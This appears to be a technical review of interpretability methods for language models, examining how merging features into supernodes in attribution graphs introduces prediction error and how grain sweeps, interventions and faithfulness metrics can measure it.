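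A fall in the original answer's probability is therefore weak evidence for a label when the intervention is this large. Many changes can disrupt the model enough to make it lose its original answer, but producing "Austin" requires features that carry information specific to Texas or Austin. Birardi and Paulo attribute the suppression to the negative multiplier, which works regardless of what a feature represents. But each random run also activated unrelated features at up to 20 times their usual strength, which could cause much of the disruption by itself.

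The results from ADAG suggest that gentler interventions are more specific. Arora and colleagues divided the neurons for a set of state-capital prompts in Llama 3.1 8B into 64 clusters and set one cluster at a time to zero. On the Dallas prompt, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. They report results for 25 clusters, and 22 of these left "Austin" at 94% or above. The clusters with clearer effects mostly fit their labels:

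| Cluster set to zero | Probability of "Austin" | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas Texas" | 52.7% | "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8% |
| "Capital city first token" | Below 1% | "Texas" rises to 93.4% |
| "Not southern capitals" | 98.4% | "Texas" falls slightly |

The change to "Texas" is the most informative result. Without the cluster that promotes the names of capitals, the model gives the state instead of its capital, as expected if that cluster handles the last step. The same ablation makes "California" the top answer on a prompt about Los Angeles and raises "Georgia" to 96.5% on a prompt about a city in Georgia.

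Other clusters have less consistent effects. Removing "Los Angeles California" leaves "Sacramento" at 89.1%, a few points below its level after most other ablations, so this cluster matters much less than its counterpart for Texas. Removing a cluster labelled "state name bias" lowers "Sacramento" to 74.2% but raises "Atlanta" from roughly a third to 43.6%. A group can therefore have opposite effects on two prompts of the same form, and a single merged edge to "the correct capital" would be wrong for one of them.

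Arora and colleagues report only the other clusters as controls for these ablations, and did not match the clusters for size or influence. Ablating a random group of neurons with the same size and total attribution as "Dallas Texas" would show how much of the fall to 52.7% comes from removing important neurons of any kind. In a separate experiment, they found that changing the activity of some clusters altered how often the model gave unsafe advice.

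Patel and colleagues tested the intermediate step on 100 prompts, half about US states and half about countries. On 97 of them, their method produced a group named after the right state or country. A manual check of the other three showed that the method had missed relevant features in two and that the pruned graph for the third had none. This score depends on the group's name, so it doesn't show that the model uses the group.

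They therefore also changed the groups' activations. Setting them to zero generally lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them generally raised it, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. Doubling is a much smaller change than multiplying by 20, so the result is more relevant to the model's ordinary behaviour. General disruption is also a less plausible explanation for the increase than for the decrease. But the test did not include matched random groups for comparison, and it showed only the direction of the effect, without checking its size against the graph's prediction.

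### Do readable groups behave alike?

Patel and colleagues also measured how well a description fits a group. In the text-detection test described earlier, a language model has to pick out the texts that activate a group's members. In feature detection, it reads a description of the group and ten descriptions of features, and has to find the only one that belongs to the group. The table gives average scores on 15 graphs that people had grouped by hand:

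| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups do about as well as the human ones on text detection and much better on feature detection. Text detection is the fairer comparison. Feature detection favours the automatic method, because a language model formed those groups by comparing the same kind of description that the test uses. People may have grouped features for reasons that the descriptions don't mention, such as their connections to later nodes. When two other language models replaced GPT-5 mini as the judge, the automatic groups still did much better on feature detection, but the human groups scored slightly higher on text detection with both.

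The wrong options in both tests come from features that aren't in any group, so a judge never has to distinguish a "Texas" feature from a "Dallas" feature in a neighbouring group. Requiring that distinction would be a harder and more useful test of whether the boundaries are in the right place. Patel and colleagues concluded from their own arithmetic test that these scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals the mechanism.

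Arora and colleagues' test of descriptions comes somewhat closer to measuring causal behaviour. A language model is given a description of what a group does to the output and predicts the group's contribution to each likely next token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual contributions. On eight human-made groups for the Dallas prompt, the average correlation was 0.81 for descriptions written by a language model and 0.65 for those written by a human expert. The model-written descriptions had an advantage, because only the best of 20 counted.

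These are predictions about the group's average contribution, so differences between its members disappear before the test begins.

### A successful swap can hide the merging error

The swap test has the same limitation, as the running example shows. Suppose an intervention multiplies the target's group state by 20, and a swap succeeds if it raises y = 3a + b above 10. The merged graph predicts 2S, where S = a + b:

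| Target state | After amplification | Actual y | Predicted y | Swap succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (20, 0) | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | (0, 20) | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Two components with no effect on y | Any values | 0 | Not applicable | No |

The group succeeds every time and the control never does, but both predictions are off by 20. A larger amplification makes the swap more likely to succeed but also increases the merging error. Birardi and Paulo amplify all the chosen target features by the same factor, so the proportions within each group stay the same as on the target prompt. Scaling the features together can't show whether the group's total is enough to predict its effect, but exchanging group states with the same total could.

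The three studies show that automatic methods can find groups whose combined activity pushes a model towards or away from particular answers, and the swaps show that these effects can be far more specific than those of random features. This is useful to someone who wants to steer a model or find the part of a graph that deals with Texas. The studies don't show that the members of a group have similar effects, or that moving one of them to another group would make the graph's predictions worse.

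The failed swaps show that a group can have a strong effect on a related topic even when its label leads to the wrong prediction. When Birardi and Paulo tried to change Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the capital. They suggest that the "Kansas" features represent cities in Kansas more generally. When they activated the company group for Oculus, the model produced "Rift", the company's product, instead of the founder's name.

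### Newer tests that come closer to prediction

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests a prediction about what a group's state means. It trains a language model further so that fewer connections account for a behaviour, in this case deciding whether Mary or John received the drink. According to an earlier explanation of this task, a group of attention heads carries a variable that determines which name the model avoids. After this training, moving that variable between inputs changed the answer as predicted in 93% of pairs, compared with 73.5% for a matched circuit in the model without the training and 64.5% for the full unmodified model. The rate was 3% for a random set of the same size and 0% for a deliberately false hypothesis.

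This is stronger evidence than a fall in the correct answer's probability, because the explanation predicts the new answer and the false hypothesis fails. But the researchers had altered the model to make its circuit simpler, and the test has only two plausible answers. A group could pass the test even if the merged graph's estimate of the effect size is badly wrong. The same study ran about 169,000 ablations and found at least one pair of interacting connections in every circuit it examined. Testing connections one at a time would miss such interactions.

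Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tests whether a feature's connections to later features help predict its effects. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a language model has to choose which of several similar features will steer a prompt. It gets descriptions of when the features are active, either alone or with their connections to later features. Anthropic reports, as a preliminary result, that the connections help. This matters for supernodes because features with similar activations can have different effects. In two cases, clusters that at first seemed to share one mechanism turned out to contain distinct ones, but Anthropic hasn't yet evaluated the full set of clusters.

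Mazur and colleagues compare predicted and actual effects in the original image model. They switch off the 30 most important features for each target, one at a time, and check whether the graph's influence scores match the changes in the other features. They do this before adding up each feature's contributions across positions, so this tests the unmerged graph. Repeating the same ablations after the merge would show how much predictive accuracy is lost in the merge.

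Other recent work is related but does not test supernodes in this way. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) automatically reduces the Dallas graph to groups that resemble the human ones, but judges the resemblance by eye. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for sets of inputs on which every interchange intervention, in both directions, gives the result a simpler model predicts. This method could identify the prompts on which a particular supernode is safe to use, but the simpler model must be supplied in advance.

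The formula closest to a merging error comes from research on shrinking networks. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) estimates the damage from replacing a set of units in one layer with something simpler. If δ is the column of changes in their activations, the estimated damage is

Q = E[g′δ + ½δ′Hδ],

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to those activations and H is the matrix of second derivatives. In words, g measures how quickly the loss changes at first, and H measures how that rate changes as the activations move further.

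The study replaces units with constants or with functions of the units that remain, but the same calculation can score a merge. In the running example, predicting 2S is equivalent to replacing both a and b with their average, S/2. In state (1, 0), this changes a by −½ and b by +½. If the loss is the squared error in y, g is zero and

H = [18 6; 6 2],

so the estimated damage is 1, which is the exact squared error. With mixed states on 10% of inputs, the average is 0.1.

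A common shortcut ignores interactions between units by keeping only the diagonal entries of H, 18 and 2. The estimate for a mixed state then rises from 1 to 2.5, because it no longer includes how raising b partly makes up for lowering a. These interactions determine whether errors in a supernode's members cancel, so the shortcut could rank groupings in the wrong order. The full formula is still an approximation for most losses, and it is least reliable when a merge changes the activations a lot. In those cases, a researcher would need to make the replacement and run the rest of the network.

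## How coarse can a grouping get before its predictions fail?

There is no merging error when every component has its own group, but the merged graph predicts almost nothing when one group contains everything. Somewhere between these extremes, the predictions become too inaccurate to use. A literature search found no study that plots merging error against the number of groups for a real circuit, so no general threshold is known, such as a safe number of features per supernode. A researcher can look for the threshold in a particular circuit by repeating the same tests at each level of coarseness.

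### Running a grain sweep

A grain sweep has six steps:

1. Choose a set of interventions on individual components, such as giving each feature the value it has on another prompt. Run the network once for each intervention and record the output.
2. Put every component in its own group. Merge the two groups whose merger raises the prediction error least, and repeat until only one group is left.
3. At each level, translate every intervention into summary values, predict the output from them, and compare the prediction with the recorded output.
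4. Plot the error against the number of groups.
5. At each level, shuffle the components among groups of the same sizes many times, and plot the average error of these random groupings.
6. Repeat the interventions on new prompts, without changing the groups or the merged graph's rules.

The network only has to run once per intervention and prompt. Trying another level or another random grouping only requires recalculating the predictions, so a sweep of hundreds of levels takes little more compute than a test of one grouping.

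The interventions have to stay the same at every level of grouping. If the researcher switched off one group at a time, the test would change as the groups grew, and the errors at different levels wouldn't be comparable. The output also has to stay equally detailed, because merging outputs can hide errors in the groups that feed them.

Step 2 produces nested groupings, so each coarse group is a union of finer ones, and its total activation can be calculated from theirs. On the data used to fit the rules, the best possible predictions therefore can't improve as groups merge. If the measured error falls, the rule for calculating the merged edges is probably at fault. Running a method like ADAG's spectral clustering separately for 16 and 64 groups generally doesn't produce nested groupings, so its error could rise or fall with coarser groups.

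The random groupings show how much of the accuracy depends on which components are together, as opposed to simply having many groups.

### A small illustration

The running example has only two components, so this made-up sweep adds four more:

y = 3a + b + 3.2c + 0.8d − 2e − 2.2f.

Each component is 0 or 1 and takes its value from its own source input, so all 64 combinations are equally likely. Each merged node keeps the sum of its members. The best prediction of a group's contribution is then that sum times the members' average weight. Merging two groups with n₁ and n₂ members and average weights m₁ and m₂ raises the mean squared error by

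¼ · n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) · (m₁ − m₂)².

The cost of a merger therefore depends mainly on how far apart the two average weights are. The table gives the root-mean-square error at each level:

| Number of groups | Components merged so far | Error | Error of random groupings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | a with c | 0.07 | 1.17 |
| 4 | Also b with d | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 3 | Also e with f | 0.12 | 2.02 |
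| 2 | a, b, c and d together; e with f | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 1 | Everything | 2.61 | 2.61 |

The error jumps ninefold when the number of groups drops from three to two. This merger joins groups with average weights of 3.1 and 0.9. The random groupings have no such jump, because they mix components with very different weights from the first merger on.

Some circuits have no sharp jump in error. If the six weights were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the errors after each merger would be 0.35, 0.50, 0.61, 1.17 and 2.09. No merger after the first doubles the error, so there is no obvious level at which to stop.

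With real data, a jump in the curve could also be noise. A jump is more convincing if it is larger than the variation between samples of prompts, and if it appears at about the same place on new prompts and with a different clustering method. The absolute size of the jump matters as well as the ratio. The first merger in the table raises the error from zero to 0.07, which is an infinite ratio but small enough for most purposes when y ranges from −4.2 to 8.

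### What moves the break

How coarse the grouping can be depends on how much error is tolerable. In this example, two groups are enough if the tolerance is 1.5, three are needed if it is 0.5, and nothing can be merged if it is 0.05.

How coarse a grouping can get also depends on the interventions used to test it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes a way to certify how well a simplified model predicts the effects of interventions. Its setting p controls how severe the swaps are, and a model faces a much milder test at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.5.

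To see the effect on the sweep, suppose that on ordinary inputs a, b, c and d are always equal to one another, and so are e and f. The two sets vary independently, and each is on half the time. Let p be the chance that a swap replaces any given component. With the same groups and prediction rules as before, the errors are:

| Intervention | Three groups | Two groups | One group |
|---|---|---|---|
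| Replace all six components from one source | 0 | 0 | 3.87 |
| Replace each with probability 0.1, from one source | 0.05 | 0.47 | 3.67 |
| Replace each with probability 0.5, from one source | 0.09 | 0.78 | 3.30 |
| Replace each from its own source | 0.12 | 1.11 | 2.61 |

With a tolerance of 0.5, two groups are enough for the first two kinds of swap, but the last two kinds need three groups. Someone who swapped only whole states would conclude that predictions first fail when two groups are merged into one.

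A different output can also change the number of groups at which predictions fail. If only e and f affected the output, merging the other four components would add no error, and two groups would have an error of just 0.07.

The coarseness of a grouping depends on how much detail each merged node keeps, as well as on the number of groups. Xia and Bareinboim warn that clustering too many values together can also lose information. In the example, the sum of a and c can be 0, 1 or 2. If the merged node records only whether at least one of them is on, the error from this pair alone rises from 0.07 to 1.27, which is more than the error of the whole two-group graph. A sweep over the number of groups should therefore use the same kind of summary at every level.

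Plain sums also depend on the units of each component. In many networks, tripling a neuron's activation and dividing its outgoing weights by three doesn't change what the network does. Doing this to a in y = 3a + b gives a component a′ = 3a with a weight of 1. The plain sum a′ + b then predicts y exactly, although the network is effectively the same. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* tested how such rescaling, by factors from 0.01 to 100, affects methods for choosing which neurons to keep. One existing method chose sets that overlapped about as much as random ones would (0.35, against about 0.33 by chance). The paper's own method, which is based on effects on the output, chose the same neurons every time. Weighting each member by its effect on later components would similarly make a grain sweep independent of the units.

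### Addition needs more than a "number" group

Addition is a good test case because a researcher can check what each feature does on every two-digit problem. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and found three main paths to the answer, 95. One path works out the final digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes answers ending in 5. The other two paths estimate the sum, one roughly and the other more precisely, and produce something like "about 92". The paths complement each other because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

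They then suppressed each group by flipping the sign of its activations. Suppressing the "\_6" group shut down the final-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Suppressing the groups for the approximate size of the two numbers disrupted the size estimates but not the final-digit path.

Now suppose someone merges all the input features into a single "number" group and keeps their total activation. Suppressing "\_6" and suppressing "about 30" both lower that total. If they lower it by the same amount, the merged graph has to predict the same result for both, although one mainly affects the final digit and the other mainly affects the size. How fine the groups need to be depends on the question:

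| Groups for the input features | What the graph can predict | What it can't predict |
|---|---|---|
| One "number" group | Suppressing the group disturbs the answer | Which part of the answer changes |
| "Final digit" and "size" | Suppressing final-digit features changes the last digit but keeps the 9 in front | Why suppressing "\_6" gives 98 and suppressing "\_9" gives 91 |
| "\_6" and "\_9" also separate | The two suppressions can have different results | The exact digit, without a further rule |

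The results don't fit a rule in which the model adds the remaining digit to itself. That rule explains 98, because 9 + 9 ends in 8, but it predicts 92 instead of 91 when "\_9" is suppressed. Even the finer groups therefore don't fully predict the answer. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the pattern, and all of these results come from one addition problem.

Ameisen and colleagues also give an argument that limits how far one can merge across layers. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a single feature takes the two digits directly as inputs and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its totals for these two problems have the same sum as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because each pair of problems uses the same digits in the same positions. At least one of the second pair must therefore also activate the feature, so it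 can't detect only sums of 5. The model needs intermediate features for particular pairs of digits, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features. A merged graph that leaves these out and connects the digits straight to "ends in 5" with additive arrows can't be right for every problem.

### Readable groups that miss the mechanism

Patel and colleagues ran their automatic grouping method on about 200 addition problems with two- and three-digit numbers. A language model then sorted the names of the resulting 1,885 groups by what they describe:

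| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Promoting a number as the answer | 542 | 29% |
| A step in the arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

Some names, such as particular digits, were too narrow to explain the calculation, and others, such as "digits and currency", were too vague. The groups were still readable. On 20 of the graphs, a language model matched features to the right group 87% of the time (chance is 10%) and picked out the right texts 70% of the time (chance is 50%).

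This is good evidence that researchers can't use readability scores to judge whether a grouping is too coarse to show the mechanism. It is weaker evidence that the groups are wrong, because Patel and colleagues classified names and didn't intervene on the groups. A group called "digit 6" could still play a distinct causal role. The model they used, Gemma-2-2B, also writes its answer one digit at a time, so the graph for 114 + 405 explains only the first digit, 5, and a path for the final digit may hardly matter there.

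Their comparison with human groups also shows that larger groups don't necessarily score worse. When they used all the features instead of only the 50 most influential, the average group grew from 4 features to 26, while the number of groups rose only from 7.1 to 8.3. The text score barely changed and the feature score rose. If merging error increased with group size, neither score would show it.

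### ADAG at 16, 64 and 256 groups

For the state-capital prompts, Arora and colleagues compared clustering methods at two levels, 16 groups and 64, using three measures of quality. The silhouette score compares each component's average distance to its own group, r, with its average distance to the nearest other group, s:

silhouette = (s − r) / max(r, s).

A score near 1 means the component is much closer to its own group than to any other, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. Size variation is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. Sign mixing is the share of pairs of components in the same group that have opposite effects on the output.

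| Method | Groups | Silhouette | Size variation | Sign mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 16 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.1% |
| ADAG | 64 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
| Variant with the best silhouette at 64 | 16 | 0.09 | 1.79 | 0.5% |
| Variant with the best silhouette at 64 | 64 | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| K-means | 16 | −0.06 | 2.97 | 14.4% |
| K-means | 64 | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |

ADAG separates components better with 64 groups than with 16, but its silhouette score at 64 is still only 0.19, which is low enough that many components lie close to the border with another group. The variant with the highest silhouette score does worse on another measure. It mixes opposite effects in 5.2% of pairs, which is why Arora and colleagues prefer their own method.

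None of these scores measures merging error. Two components a and b with the same inputs get a perfect silhouette score and no sign mixing if y = 3a + b is the only output and no other component is nearby, but merging them still causes errors. Sign mixing also doesn't count pairs that have opposite effects on four of five possible answers and the same effect on the fifth. The silhouette score can't be calculated for a whole sweep, because it isn't defined for a single group.

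For addition, Arora and colleagues used 256 groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, based on all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99. Some groups had clear roles. For example, a group labelled "sums near 42" was mostly active when the sum was around 40 or 140. On the problem 18 + 24, they set more than 50 groups to zero, one at a time, and also doubled each one. The top answer was 42 every time. Removing "sums near 42" left the correct answer with a probability of 93.8%, about the same as after most other ablations.

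These groups still matter. Removing a group for even sums raised the probabilities of the odd answers 41 and 43 to 2.8% and 1.5%, although these answers hardly appear after most other ablations. With so many groups, each one probably carries only a small part of the calculation, and others can make up for its loss. Ameisen and colleagues changed the answer by suppressing a single group, but they used a different model and flipped the group's sign instead of setting it to zero, so the coarseness of the grouping may not explain the difference. A more informative test would join related groups, such as all those for even sums, and remove them together.

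### Pruning curves measure something else

The closest thing to a published grain curve for attribution graphs comes from pruning. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report the completeness of the graph at four pruning thresholds:

| Nodes kept | Completeness | Loss per node removed since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 | – |
| 137 | 0.83 | 0.0004 |
| 55 | 0.70 | 0.0016 |
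| 27 | 0.58 | 0.0043 |

Each node removed does more damage than the one before, as expected when the least influential nodes go first. Four points on one prompt aren't enough to show a sharp break.

These figures measure what is lost by dropping nodes, not by merging them. If someone merged the 236 nodes into 27 groups, even random ones, completeness would stay at 0.87. A diagram with 27 boxes can therefore have a completeness of 0.58 if the researcher dropped nodes or 0.87 if they merged them, and the error from merging would still be unknown. A researcher who both drops and merges nodes should vary one while keeping the other fixed.

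### Groups can also be too fine

A single feature may be too specific to represent what a researcher wants to explain. In the test by Ameisen and colleagues, no feature was active on all twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", so a graph of separate features would have different nodes for different prompts, even if the model does much the same thing on each. Sometimes specific features also take over part of a general one, which can leave, for example, a feature for US cities that isn't active for New York or Los Angeles.

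On new prompts, the finest grouping may therefore do worse than a slightly coarser one. Suppose that in the six-component example, c is never on in the prompts used to build the graph. If every component is separate, the graph has no arrow for c and misses its contribution of 3.2 when a new prompt switches it on. If the researcher has grouped c with a because their descriptions are similar, the graph predicts 3 and is off by only 0.2. As groups merge, the error on new prompts could then fall at first and rise once the groups become too coarse. Tracing each new prompt from scratch would avoid the missing arrow, but the result would no longer be a prediction from the original graph.

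A smaller transcoder has more general features but captures less of the network's computation. Ameisen and colleagues think researchers probably need dictionaries with features at several levels of generality. Several teams have proposed dictionaries of this kind, called Matryoshka dictionaries.

The type of transcoder also affects how coarse the graph is, even before any features are grouped. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", using a separate transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. However, the layer-by-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthening each other, which the cross-layer graph can't show. If the original model also does this, the cross-layer graph leaves out a real part of the mechanism.

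### Testing at a coarser level than the graph

A circuit can be tested at a different level of detail from the one used in its graph. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits made of attention heads, MLPs and the connections between them. In the main task, the model had to copy a sequence, continuing "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They used tokens of different frequencies and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models by repeatedly removing connections that had little effect.

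One study compared two ways of testing a circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the connections that the circuit-finding method selected. A source-level test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. If an attention head has 40 outgoing connections and the circuit includes three, the source-level test leaves all 40 working. Testing at the source level instead of the edge level raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

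The choice between source-level and edge-level tests also affected the conclusions about the mechanism. The edge-level tests suggested that the model handles rare and common tokens similarly, even though their circuits had different connections. Connections found for one frequency range also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most frequency ranges achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The source-level test obscured this because it kept so many additional connections. The methods are able to detect a difference in mechanism, since they did so on a separate task where small models used two different rules.

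Tests of supernodes can have the same weakness. When a researcher changes a group in the full network, its members can act through connections that the diagram doesn't show, so the intervention can succeed even if the diagram's arrows would not be enough to produce the effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that repeated runs on tokens of similar frequency selected different connections that worked about equally well. A researcher who varies the coarseness of a grouping but starts from only one clustering could likewise mistake an arbitrary choice for a property of the network.

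The right grain may also vary within a network. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, prune at five levels at once: whole transformer blocks, attention heads, MLPs, and individual neurons in the attention and MLP layers. Each unit has a trainable mask m between 0 and 1, and its output becomes

m · (normal activation) + (1 − m) · (activation on an altered prompt).

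Training rewards masks that preserve the model's output while switching off as many units as possible. If training sets an MLP's mask to zero, all the MLP's neurons are switched off too.

Pruning individual neurons showed that many neurons inside components that coarser methods keep are irrelevant to the task. Which components mattered also depended on the task. Every MLP was essential for working out which of two people received something, but most could be removed when the model only had to complete a date range with a later year. Pruning removes components rather than merging them, so these results don't measure merging error. But they suggest that a sweep over group sizes shouldn't force every part of a circuit to use the same size, since the best grouping may keep single neurons separate in one layer and treat another layer as a single node.

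## How should the behaviour that a grouped graph misses be reported?

A grouped graph's wrong prediction can come from the replacement model or the pruning rather than the grouping, so a report should give the error each step adds as well as the total. A researcher can measure these errors by running the same interventions on the network, the local replacement model, the pruned graph before grouping, and the grouped graph.

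Every intervention has to be included at all four stages. If pruning has removed a feature, the pruned and merged graphs predict that changing it has no effect. Leaving that intervention out because the graph has no node for the feature would hide part of the loss from pruning.

### The error that each step adds

Suppose that switching off a group lowers the answer's logit by 10 in the network, and that the other three stages predict falls of 8, 7 and 9:

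| Stage | Fall in the logit | Error against the network | Difference from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 10 | – | – |
| Replacement model | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Pruned graph | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Merged graph | 9 | 1 | 2 |

The merge changes the prediction by 2, yet the error against the network drops from 3 to 1 because the merge cancels part of the earlier errors. The signed changes (−2, −1 and +2) add up to the final error of −1, but their sizes add up to 5. Mean squared errors have the same problem unless errors from different steps are unrelated, so that their products average zero.

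A report should include both the error against the network and the difference from the previous stage. Changes in the error against the network always add up to the total, but a change can be negative if a merge's error happens to cancel an earlier one, which makes a bad merge look like an improvement. The difference from the previous stage measures the grouping itself better, because the cancellation may not happen on other prompts.

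How the error divides between pruning and merging also depends on what the researcher prunes. In the running example, where y = 3a + b, suppose the researcher prunes b and the graph predicts 3a. Pruning then causes a mean squared error of 0.5, because b is on half the time, and a group containing only a has no merging error. If b instead stays and shares a node with a, pruning causes no error and merging causes an error of 0.1 when states occur at their natural rates. The graph with no merging error therefore has the larger total error.

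Some published comparisons leave out a source of error. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the network with the replacement model, they kept attention patterns fixed in both, so their figures exclude any error from fixing attention.

Different measures of a single step can also give very different impressions. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of only about 11.5%, but the replacement model built from it matched the network's top token just half the time. The second test used only prompts that the network got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate would probably have been higher on easier prompts.

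### What the usual scores leave out

Normalized faithfulness measures how much of a behaviour a circuit reproduces. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define it as

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

where b is the network's score on an ordinary input, b′ is its score on an altered input, and m is the circuit's score on the ordinary input, with everything outside the circuit held at its values from the altered one. On the task with Mary and John, the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The altered input replaces the second "John" with a third name, which makes the two answers about equally likely. A circuit that does as well as the network gets 1, and one that does no better than the altered input gets 0. Scores can also be negative or above 1.

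For a merged graph, m is the score that the graph predicts. In the running example, with (0,0) as the altered input, the merged graph has a faithfulness of 1 for state (1,1), 0.67 for (1,0) and 2 for (0,1).

Comparing two logits ignores every other token. Suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 90%, "John" 5% and "them" 5%, while the graph predicts 45%, 2.5% and 52.5%. "Mary" is 18 times as likely as "John" in both cases, so if the network and the graph also agree on the altered input, the faithfulness is exactly 1, even though the graph's top token is "them" instead of "Mary".

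The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the graph's probabilities from the network's would detect this. It is 0.78 bits here and would be 0 if the predictions were identical. It doesn't require a list of right and wrong answers, so it works for any task. But it doesn't show which tokens are wrong, and it gives little weight to unlikely answers. If the network gives an answer a 1% chance and the graph gives it 0.01%, that answer adds less than 0.07 bits.

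A graph can also miss some of the network's behaviour by doing the task better than the network does. If the network answers 80% of prompts correctly and the graph answers all of them correctly, the graph agrees with the network on only 80% of prompts and reproduces none of its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore compares a circuit's choice from a set of candidate answers with the network's choice rather than with the correct answer. It makes sense to report agreement separately for the prompts that the network gets wrong.

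For numerical outputs, the usual figure is the share of variance unexplained:

share unexplained = mean squared error / variance of the actual output.

In the running example, the best prediction from S has a mean squared error of 0.1 when states occur naturally, and the variance of y is 3.7, so S leaves 2.7% of the variance unexplained. When a and b vary independently, the error is 0.5 and the variance is 2.5, so S leaves 20% unexplained. The unexplained share rises more than sevenfold because the error is five times as large and the variance is about a third smaller.

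As with recovered loss, easy inputs make this figure look better. Among inputs with S = 1 alone, 100% of the variance is unexplained.

### Completeness and replacement scores

Reports on attribution graphs often give a completeness score and a replacement score, both introduced by Ameisen and colleagues. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or input tokens, weighted by how much the node influences the output:

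completeness = Σ I(1 − e) / Σ I,

where the sums run over the nodes, I is a node's influence on the output, and e is the share of its input that comes from error nodes. In a pruned graph, input from the removed nodes counts as error too.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens through features. It is stricter than completeness, because a path doesn't count if it passes through even one error node. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, completeness is 0.8, but only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence on the output can be traced back through three steps to the input tokens. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was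 only 0.37. Graphs built with per-layer transcoders tend to have longer paths, which probably explains much of the gap.

Both scores are calculated from the absolute sizes of the edges inside the graph, without changing anything in the network, so neither is a causal test. On the Dallas prompt, the automatic groups scored much higher than the human ones on both, but Birardi and Paulo found that the two sets redirected the model's answer about equally often.

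The scores can also change with the type of prompt. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measured both scores on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, and both rose with the length of the conversation. One suggested reason is that longer conversations spread the computation over more features. A higher score on longer prompts therefore doesn't prove that the explanation is better.

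"Completeness" also has a second meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses it for a causal measure of what remains after ablating the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 0 instead of 1. Because the two meanings are easy to confuse, a report should always define the term.

### Choices that change the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much a score can depend on the test. They found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same procedure. They also retested a well-known circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, which had originally recovered 87% of the network's logit difference. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, and in one version the median was well above 100%. Using activations from other inputs instead of averages lowered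 the score, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions. The number of prompts used to compute the average activations also affected the score.

The type of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to explain. One example is a tiny transformer built to calculate the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting it to zero removes the position information and breaks the calculation. Similarly, swapping activations between two maths prompts would miss features that only indicate that a prompt is about maths, because those features are active in both. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation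 experiments with average activations, a sensible way to check whether a conclusion depends on the type of ablation.

Stronger interventions usually produce larger errors. In state (1,0) of the running example, switching off the group lowers y by 3, while the merged graph predicts a drop of 2. Flipping the group's sign lowers y by 6, while the graph predicts a drop of 4. The error doubles from 1 to 2 but is still a third of the effect. In a real network, thresholds can also change the relative error. Researchers should therefore choose the intervention strengths in advance and report the error in the original units alongside the size of the effect.

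The order of averaging can turn a bad result into a perfect one. If (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common, the same predictions give three different results:

| Calculation | Result | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Average the predicted and actual effects, then divide | 1 | 1 |
| Divide for each state, then average | 1.33 | 1 |
| Take each ratio's distance from 1, then average | 0.67 | 0 |

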